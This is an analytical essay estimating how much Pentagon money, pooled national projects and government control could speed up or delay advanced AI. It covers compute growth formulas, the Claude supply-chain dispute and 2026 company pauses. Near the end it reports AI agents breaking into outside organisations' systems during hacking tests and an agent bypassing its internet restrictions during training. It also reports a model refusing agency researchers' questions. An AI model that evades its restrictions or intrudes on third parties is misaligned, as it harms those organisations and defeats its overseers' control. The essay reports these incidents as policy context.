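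That estimate is six years old and could not include secret contracts, so the true figure today might be many times higher. But even ten times as much, $16 billion, would be slightly less than the Chinese company Alibaba alone plans to spend per year. In February 2025, it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Military and commercial work are also harder to separate in China, because the state can direct private companies towards military goals without the cost appearing in a defence budget.

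In March 2024 France's defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced an agency for military AI with about €300 million a year. This is less than 1% of the French defence budget, though it excludes AI that the armed forces buy as part of larger weapons. Mistral, the leading French AI laboratory, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, more than five times the agency's annual funding.

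## How much sooner could extra defence money bring advanced AI?

At current growth rates, the $29.5 billion that the Pentagon has requested for AI data centres would bring growth in computing power forward by about nine days. This estimate assumes that Congress approves the whole sum, the Pentagon spends it within a year, and none of it replaces private money. The gain could be much larger if one laboratory received all the money or if private investment collapsed, but it could be zero if chips are scarce.

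### From dollars to days

Suppose the compute that the industry buys for AI multiplies by *g* every year, and defence money adds a share *s* to it. Without that money, the industry would have reached the same level a little later. The time gained, *d*, is therefore the time that ordinary growth needs to multiply compute by 1 + *s*:

*g*^*d* = 1 + *s*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the answer in years:

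*d* = ln(1 + *s*) / ln(*g*)

If compute doubles every year, for example, a ministry that doubles it once gains exactly one year.

The share *s* is defence spending as a fraction of private spending, multiplied by additionality. The $29.5 billion is 4.1% of the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026. If all of it is additional, *s* is 0.041. If half of it replaces private money, *s* is about 0.02.

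Choosing *g* is harder, because some parts of AI computing grow faster than others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, gives three useful rates in *Trends in AI* (2026). The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Each year, a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, so purchases of compute would grow at roughly that rate if spending stayed constant.

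| Defence money in one year | Share added | Gain if *g* = 5 | Gain if *g* = 2.5 | Gain if *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion, half of it additional | 2.0% | 5 days | 8 days | 18 days |
| $29.5 billion | 4.1% | 9 days | 16 days | 36 days |
| $244 billion | 34% | 2 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| $725 billion | 100% | 5 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| $2.9 trillion | 400% | 12 months | 21 months | 4 years |

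If compute is growing fivefold a year, a defence ministry would have to spend four times as much as the companies do to gain a year through money alone. That is $2.9 trillion, twice the Pentagon's entire budget request for fiscal 2027. The same money gains more time in a slow-growing industry, because the industry would have taken longer to reach the same level by itself.

Nine days is probably too high for the actual request. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies' plans had barely changed by the end of October, at $720 billion to $740 billion. But the Pentagon could not spend much of the money before 2027, when the companies expect to spend more. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for that year, which would cut the gain to six days. If the Pentagon spread its money over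 four years, each year's share would be worth about two days, even at 2026 levels of private spending.

Extra defence money could bring advanced AI slightly sooner than this if it also drew in private money. If every public dollar drew in another 54 cents, as Moretti and his colleagues estimated for American aerospace, the gain would rise from nine days to about two weeks.

The gain also fades unless the ministry keeps increasing its spending as fast as the companies do. If it buys chips only once, while the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, then after two years its purchase will amount to less than 1% of what the companies are buying, and the gain will have shrunk from nine days to one or two.

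All of these figures measure how much sooner compute would reach a given level, not how much sooner AGI would arrive. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, reaching that level nine days early might not bring AGI forward at all.

### More money for the same chips

The formula assumes that extra money buys extra chips, which is doubtful in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

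If factories are already making as many chips as they can, a Pentagon order raises prices and leaves private buyers with fewer chips, without increasing the total. Additionality is then close to zero, and so is the time gained. Leading laboratories might even lose time. If the Pentagon took 3.9% of the chips (its share of the combined spending) and used them to run existing models, private buyers would be set back about nine days.

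Chip factories are one of several constraints. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) expected chip production to grow only 1.65-fold a year, because few plants can package advanced chips or make the fast memory that goes with them. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Microsoft had the money to spend, but in October it cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because, as Fitzgerald reports, other companies were late in delivering capacity.

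The leading laboratories do not seem to be short of money either. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A supplier, either Google or the chip company Broadcom, guarantees most of this debt, but investors also accepted $4.5 billion with no such guarantee. Another $29.5 billion from a ministry would do little for a company that can already borrow more than that.

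Defence money might help more if it increased supply. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* that the Pentagon's plan includes a National Security Investment Fund for energy systems and manufacturing capacity, among other things. But Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that new equipment for an existing chip factory takes about two years to order, install and bring into full use, and that a new advanced factory takes four to five. A new factory the government funded in 2027 would therefore not produce many chips until around 2031.

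### If one laboratory got it all

A defence ministry could have a larger effect by giving all its money to one developer. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Epoch AI notes. An extra $29.5 billion would increase that by 59%. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, so the formula gives a gain of four months.

If OpenAI spent the full $200 million of its actual Pentagon contract on compute, it would gain about one day.

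If OpenAI started behind the leading laboratory, or got its extra chips by outbidding its rivals, those chips would speed up its own progress more than the world's.

The formula is most misleading for a small laboratory. One that spends $3 billion a year on compute would have nearly eleven times as much with the Pentagon's money, a gain of about 18 months at fivefold growth. But its $32.5 billion would still be much less than OpenAI spends, so it would be catching up on work that others had already done, without improving the most advanced AI in the world.

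### An Apollo programme for AI

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) is the most detailed published estimate of what a national project could do. Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could manage if the government pooled the country's AI chips and bought more, with spending on the scale of earlier national programmes. They were not predicting or recommending such a project.

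They started with a budget. NASA received about 0.8% of US GDP at the height of the Apollo programme, which would be $244 billion a year in 2025. (They count all of NASA's spending, so this is twice the share that Aschenbrenner gives for Apollo.)

They then worked out how much compute that would buy, assuming that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and that chips would become 30% better value each year. Running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, all of the chips together would perform about 1.2e29 calculations (FLOP), or 12 followed by 28 zeros.

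As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in the chip company Nvidia's sales to American customers. This would give the United States the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a yardstick. They calculated that these could perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. The speed used in the first estimate gives 1.9e29, closer to their headline figure of 2e29. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be about 500 times as large as the largest up to then, for xAI's Grok 3, and 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

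The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply it because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the president put a project's orders ahead of everyone else's.

They concluded that the project could carry out a 2e29 FLOP run by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of schedule. Epoch AI had judged that runs of this size would probably be feasible by 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

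The time gained depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. Starting from Grok 3's release in February 2025, fourfold annual growth would reach 2e29 FLOP in August 2029, so a project that reached it by the end of 2027 would be 20 months early. With the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI now reports, the industry would reach it by the end of 2028, and the project would be only a year early.

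Berg and Ho also estimated that pooling the chips would by itself gain about a year. They thought putting all the chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula gives a similar gain of 10 months for four times the compute and 12 months for five times.

The government would speed up AI development mainly by pooling chips that several companies were using separately and devoting them all to one model. Berg and Ho noted that $244 billion a year was roughly what American buyers would have been spending anyway if the trend continued, so the total number of chips would be much the same with or without the project.

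### The same budget in 2026

The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is about three times the budget that Berg and Ho used. If a government added $244 billion now, and all of it bought extra chips, it would gain about two months at fivefold growth. Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI is already approaching 3% of US GDP, nearly four times NASA's share at the height of Apollo.

Pooling compute could still gain more time than that. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Merging the three would have given OpenAI's researchers at most 2.4 times as much compute, a gain of about six months. Including Google's and Meta's AI laboratories, the total was probably under half of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide. That would be at most 4.7 times what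 OpenAI had, a gain of just under a year.

These are upper limits, because the laboratories also use their chips to serve customers. A merged project would have to turn many of those customers away or leave some of its chips out of training. Pooling also depends more on authority than on money, and a merged organisation might work more slowly than the separate laboratories did.

A national project with 27 million H100 equivalents may have a much smaller advantage by the time it could assemble them. Dean projected that the leading AI company would have 15 to 20 million by the end of 2027. If he is right, the national project would have only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many as the company, and would be two to four months ahead.

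### Work that money cannot hurry

Even if a government could buy all the chips it wanted, it would need data centres to house them. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, and costs $38 billion before it opens, so the $29.5 billion request would not pay for a whole one. If Congress approved the money in January 2027 and construction started at once, the chips would start running in early 2029, too late to make any difference if AGI arrives in 2028.

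Delays also get longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning and use, because the laboratory first needs new buildings, then new power stations, and eventually new chip factories. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's compute spending would grow 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to triple it in 2026. A government could also shorten some delays, for instance by issuing permits faster.

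Another limit is that some training runs have to follow one another. Researchers test a new design on small models before they risk an expensive run, and the results of each test determine the next. Three successive tests of three months each would take nine months, however many chips the laboratory had. Berg and Ho acknowledge that this could hold back a 500-fold jump, and suggest it may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

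There is also a practical limit to the length of the final training run. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Beyond about nine months, it is usually better to wait and start with newer chips and methods, and runs will reach that length around May 2027 if the trend continues. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute, so that growth could then slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Slower growth would make defence money slightly more useful, increasing the time gained from nine days to eleven.

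Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the time that extra money saves. In the same work, Epoch AI estimates that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, with a plausible range from a half to a sixth. If progress depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, that product grows 15-fold a year, and the Pentagon's 4.1% saves five days instead of nine.

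But researchers also need compute to find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on how much compute goes into experiments. In that model, more chips lead to better methods as well as larger training runs, and after a short delay the gain returns to nine days.

Their assumption rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips. METR's findings at Anthropic give some reason to doubt the assumption, since the evaluators did not think faster growth in training compute explained the recent speed-up there. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, also concludes that there is a good chance a compute shortage would not stop AI from rapidly improving its own software. If so,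 a defence ministry that wanted AGI sooner would gain little by buying chips.

### What forecasters assume about spending

Compute-based forecasts of AGI have to make assumptions about future spending, and those assumptions affect how much difference defence money appears to make.

Older forecasts often limited how much could be spent on AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. It capped spending on the largest training run at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which for the United States would now be somewhat over $300 billion. The whole industry already invests about three times that much, but no single run comes near the cap, since OpenAI spends only $50 billion a year on all its compute.

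With a ceiling like this, government money appears to make a large difference. Once private spending reaches 1% of GDP and stops rising, compute grows only about as fast as chips improve, roughly 1.5-fold a year. If a government then added another 0.8% of GDP, NASA's share at the height of Apollo, the compute needed for advanced AI would arrive 17 months sooner. But if a forecaster set the ceiling at what a government might spend in an emergency, the forecast already includes that money, and adding it again would count it twice.

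CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expected the growth of compute to slow, and thought researchers would have to rely more on other approaches. Spending has so far risen faster than even some aggressive forecasts. Dean assumed spending on AI data centres would be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and the industry is close to the 2027 figure a year early. He doesn't list defence ministries separately among the owners and users of AI chips. The US defence department would fall under the "rest of the US", whose share of the chips he expected to halve by 2027.

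At the other extreme, an economic model called GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls this result dubious because investors do not know what returns they will get and are more likely to increase spending in steps, checking the results of each.

Whitfill and colleagues took their spending path from OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their model, the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to compute's growth rate, so halving one rate halves the other. They found that AI able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend suggests. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

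They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The length of tasks the models could complete rose fairly steadily with training compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They do not consider this decisive. If they are even roughly right, the Pentagon's request could speed up AI by days, much less than the years of delay that a slowdown in private spending could cause.

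### If private investment halved

Defence money would matter most if private money ran out, and there are some signs that it could. After their third-quarter results in late October, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in one day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and all of them except Microsoft had spent more cash than they took in. But the companies had just raised their spending to a record, and Google still had more demand for its data centres than it could meet, so these signs are not a forecast of collapse.

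Suppose, though, that their investment falls by half, from $725 billion to $362.5 billion a year, and stays there. Compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year as chips improved, but it would reach a given level about 21 months later than if spending had stayed at $725 billion.

In these conditions, $29.5 billion would gain 70 days, almost eight times as many as during the boom. The money would be twice as large a share of private spending, and each percentage point would gain about four times as many days because the industry would be growing much more slowly. A government that spent $100 billion a year would gain seven months, and one that spent $244 billion would recover about 15 of the 21 lost months.

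A larger share of the money would probably also fund work that would not otherwise happen. Factories would have spare capacity, and laboratories with good projects might be unable to borrow. Public money would then replace lost funding, as the Air Force's did when it rescued the Whirlwind computer.

The government might not have to provide all the money itself. According to Epoch AI's account of Anthropic's borrowing, investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest block of the debt that Broadcom guaranteed, but wanted 8.5% on the debt it didn't guarantee. Part of the difference is because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first. In a slump, suppliers like Broadcom might no longer be willing to take the risk of guaranteeing debt, and a defence ministry could do so instead. The Pentagon can already lend industry up to $200 billion. If it lent all of that for AI computing within a year,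 advanced AI would arrive about 13 months sooner.

Restoring the old rate of growth would cost much more than making up part of the shortfall. For compute to double each year instead of growing 1.5-fold, total spending would have to rise by a third every year. If private spending stayed at $362.5 billion, the government would be spending nearly $500 billion a year by the third year, more than the companies.

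A government rescue is far from certain, because a crash might convince politicians that AI had been oversold, as the head of DARPA's computing office concluded in 1987. A successful rescue would bring AGI sooner than a slump without intervention, but still later than if the boom had continued.

A forecaster therefore has to multiply the gain by the chance that all this happens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the slump has a 20% chance of happening, and that an Apollo-sized rescue has a 10% chance if the slump happens. The 15 months recovered would then add only 0.3 months, or about nine days, to the average gain.

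## Would national-security control speed AI development up or slow it down?

National-security control could speed AI development up or slow it down. A government that took over AI development might gain most of a year by giving one project everybody's chips, but it might lose that time by managing the project badly. The US government has not tried this. So far it has used its national-security powers mainly to get existing models to the military and intelligence agencies sooner, and to set the terms of their use. This has had little visible effect on how fast companies develop new models.

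### What a government can order

A priority rating under the Defense Production Act requires a supplier to fill the rated order before its others. Suppose a factory makes 50 large gas turbines a year and has sold them all for the next three years. With a rating, a data centre could get its turbine this year, but the factory would still make only 50, so another customer, perhaps a city's electricity company, would wait longer. AI development gains because the turbine would otherwise have powered something else. Ratings on AI chips would help much less, since those chips already go to AI developers and cloud companies. Most advanced AI chips also come from factories in Taiwan, and an American president cannot tell those factories whose order to fill first.

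President Biden's October 2023 executive order applied the Defense Production Act to AI, but only to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden and Trump both tried to open federal land to AI data centres. In his last week in office, in January 2025, Biden told the defence and energy departments each to find at least three sites that companies could lease. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that also aims to speed up federal permits for data centres needing more than 100 megawatts. The next day the Department of Energy named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

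It is too early to measure how much time this has saved, since a gigawatt data centre that broke ground in mid-2026 would not open until the second half of 2028. I expect the saving to be modest, because most American data centres are on private land and have to wait for local permits and a grid connection, which a federal order doesn't provide.

The formula used above for money also gives a rough estimate here. Suppose a tenth of new computing power goes on federal sites and opens six months early, while the industry's total grows 2.5-fold a year. The industry would then have about 6% more computing power at any moment than it otherwise would, a gain of about three weeks. At the same growth rate, the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request would gain 16 days. The land and permits cost the government very little, but they help only if builders can find enough chips to fill the buildings early.

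The administration's newest plan for government computing again depends on Congress for funding. On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for secure AI data centres and a test range, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The memorandum does not invoke the Defense Production Act or pool any company's chips.

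### One project instead of several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered the effects of pooling AI projects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. By "Western" they mostly mean American. They count AI development as centralised if only one project does pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. A forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, explains that a government could merge all the existing projects or shut down all but the leader. The choice matters for speed because a merger has to combine teams with different code and habits, whereas closing the rivals leaves the best team intact and gives it their chips, but may waste their researchers.

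National-security control might speed up AI development by creating a bigger pool of compute, which Berg and Ho of Epoch AI estimated could save about a year. Hadshar and Davidson list several things that could cancel this gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects might mean fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off most of the supply of advanced chips.

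China might also respond by centralising its own AI work. That would be bad for US strategy, because the American lead might not grow at all, but it points towards AGI arriving sooner somewhere in the world, since two countries would be hurrying instead of one.

Hadshar and Davidson treat security mainly as protection against theft. They expect a single project to be harder to steal from but to attract more serious attacks. They do not list security rules among the factors that could slow development, but strict rules could do so. Many of the best researchers in American laboratories are foreign citizens, who might not get a clearance, and the rest might have to ask permission before discussing a result with another team.

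National-security control could also slow AI development by reducing its funding. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a project without competitors has less reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply, which worries them because it would leave everyone else with less power. Sales also pay for the next generation of chips, so a national project that stopped selling might need the government to replace private investment that is now hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

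They also say that going faster could make the last stage slower. If pooling gave the United States a large lead, it would have time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence to work on safety. They doubt that it would pause, because a project sold to voters as a race against China would be politically hard to stop. They find the effect on racing unclear. Their best guess is that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, a reason that has little bearing on timing.

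Some critics are much more confident that pooling would slow progress in AI capabilities, and they expect a large slowdown. They reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project because hardly anyone was working on a bomb before it began, whereas an AI project would replace several well-funded companies that already have good reasons to hurry. They compare it instead to nuclear fusion. In their account, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until a faction that wanted ever larger machines of a single design won most of the government money, and progress then became very slow.

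Fusion is weaker evidence than it sounds that centralisation slows research. Today's fusion companies depend on magnets and electronics that nobody had in the 1960s, so perhaps fusion was too hard then, and governments centralised it because the machines were so expensive. The critics' point about management seems stronger to me. The pace of research depends on thousands of small decisions about code, meetings and who gets chips. With five companies, the world gets the results of the best-run one, whereas a single project depends on whatever management the government chooses.

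A merged project could work more slowly than separate companies and still reach AGI sooner if pooling gave it a large enough head start. Suppose the head start is 10 months and the project then works at 80% of the companies' pace. If AGI was 36 months away without the merger, the project has 26 months of progress left, which takes it 32.5 months, so AGI arrives three and a half months sooner. At 60% of the old pace, the remaining work takes about 43 months, and AGI arrives about seven months later than it would have without the merger. In general, a merger with a head start of *h* months that continues at a fraction *r* of the old pace saves time only if AGI was less than *h*/(1 − *r*) months away.

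| Pace after the merger | AGI must be closer than this for the merger to save time | The same, if merging also costs six months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 months | 40 months |
| 80% | 50 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 8 months |

Someone who expects AGI in a year and a half can therefore think a merger would speed it up, while someone who expects it in six years thinks a merger would delay it, even if they agree about how badly governments run laboratories. A government is also most likely to step in late, when a head start matters most and bad management has less time to erode it.

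Evidence from real mergers would help show whether combining laboratories speeds up AI development or slows it down. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and the combined laboratory released its first Gemini model that December. Nobody knows when the two would have produced a comparable model if they had stayed separate. An evaluator with access to internal data, as METR had at Anthropic, could compare a laboratory's progress per unit of compute before and after a merger.

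It would also help to know where new methods come from. If several companies tend to discover the same improvement within a few months of one another, losing some of them would slow progress only a little. If each discovers different things and the rest copy them, the critics are probably right. Third, once the government has built a large classified data centre, it would be useful to compare the project's schedule with a company's for one of the same size.

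### How a model reaches a headquarters

Armed forces are slow to adopt AI. Suppose a company releases a better planning model and a military headquarters wants it. An official first has to authorise it, which means testing it and accepting the security risk in writing. Technicians then install it on computers approved for secret data and cut off from the public internet, and they have to repeat some of this work for each update. A contracting office negotiates the price and the permitted uses. Finally, the headquarters needs money that it can legally spend on software. If each of these four steps took three months and none could overlap, the headquarters would get the model a year after its release.

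In NSPM-11, Trump tries to shorten the first three steps. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. By the same deadline, they had to submit standard testing methods and begin sharing models and data across secure networks. He also told agencies to ensure, in contracts or otherwise, that no company could switch off or alter a model that soldiers depend on. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

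A memorandum cannot provide funding, however. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that commands buy most of their software with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours. The Pentagon has a dedicated software account, but only as a limited pilot. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, depleted the operations and maintenance accounts months before the end of the financial year. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defence. None of it was specifically for the AI software that Trump's directives call for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details.

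Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges its commercial interest in the funding he wants. That interest is a reason to discount his claim that the whole strategy is at risk. His description of the accounts is easier to accept because he links to budget documents and news reports that anyone can check.

Slow military purchasing doesn't necessarily slow AI development. By the time the military starts the paperwork to buy a model, the company has finished it and is probably training the next one. Leading laboratories get only about 1% of their revenue from defence, so a year's delay in a military contract barely changes what they can spend. A delay could matter more to the smaller companies that adapt models for military use, since most of them depend on government contracts. If some of them went bankrupt, soldiers would get worse software,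 but general AI development would hardly slow.

Davidson describes an extreme version of the gap between development and adoption in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. If AI made technology advance 30 times as fast as it recently has, a military that took three years to buy equipment would fall behind by about 90 years of progress at the recent pace. He fears that a company or a small group of officials could then overpower the armed forces with perhaps $10 billion of newer technology. The 30-fold speed-up is an assumption, and new weapons would still need factories. But the scenario makes sense only because technology can develop quickly even while military procurement is slow.

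### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's Claude had already completed this process when the Pentagon dropped the model. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the American armed forces had been using it on classified systems.

The dispute was about permitted uses. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude to fight with lethal autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted no such limits, and in January 2026 he told his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The following dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him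 three days to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the law covering the risk that an adversary might compromise military systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judge also found it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)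 explains, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm.

Part of the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had also objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle.

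On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

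The exclusion does not seem to have slowed Anthropic's development of new models. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars of business, though its lawyers have an incentive to choose a high figure. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract, by listing its shares. The speed-up that METR measured at the company also covers the months of the dispute. Anthropic chose to give up a customer it could afford to lose, and a company with only military customers could not have refused so easily.

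### Who has held AI back

The government's other main intervention in 2026 was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who use it to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

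According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted only 14. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed signing that draft. The final order expressly rules out using it to require a licence or approval for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

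A 30-day wait would delay customers more than developers. While officials test a finished model, the company can use it in its own research and start training the next one. The wait would slow development only if the company needed money from sales or lessons from early users to continue.

Companies chose most of the other restraints themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it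 had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 1 September OpenAI classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as a critical cyber risk under its own safety rules, and limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Later that month an agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

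OpenAI's two-week pause was longer than the nine days that the Pentagon's $29.5 billion might gain. It probably delayed AI in general by much less than two weeks, since it covered only some of OpenAI's training and the other companies carried on. Companies still released a dozen major models in October and November, though they may have trained some of these earlier. The pauses show that companies in fierce competition can stop for a few weeks when something goes wrong. It is unclear whether a national project would stop more readily, because it would have no domestic rivals but its leaders might fear that China would overtake it.

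The US government has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened the rules several times. It has also loosened them. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a shortage of money.

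But slowing China does little to delay the first AGI if the United States would have built it first anyway. When chips are scarce, the export controls may help American developers a little by leaving more chips for them to buy. The controls could delay AGI indirectly if a bigger American lead made Washington less anxious to race, or hasten it if they pushed China into a larger programme of its own.

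The effects on development in the table are judgements.

| Restraint | Who chose it | Effect on the development of new models |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip exports to China, since 2022 | US government | Slows Chinese developers; unclear for the first AGI |
| Exclusion of Claude, March 2026 | Pentagon, after Anthropic refused its terms | None visible |
| Up to 30 days of early government access, June 2026 | US government, with voluntary participation | Little, as it delays release |
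| Training pauses, summer 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably days or weeks at those companies |
| Limits on Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | OpenAI | Almost none |
| Pause on tool use and cancelled release, September 2026 | OpenAI | Some delay at OpenAI, of unknown length |

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government began to take a closer interest in AI after the summer's incidents. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 4 October Trump, who now prefers to call AI "super intelligence", set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend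 what the government should do.

At its first meeting in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's scientific advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Hegseth is a member, and the Pentagon's head of research is one of three vice-chairs, so people who want AI for the armed forces are well placed to influence its work. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter covers the possible harm from too much regulation as well as the risks of AI. It also covers whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents.

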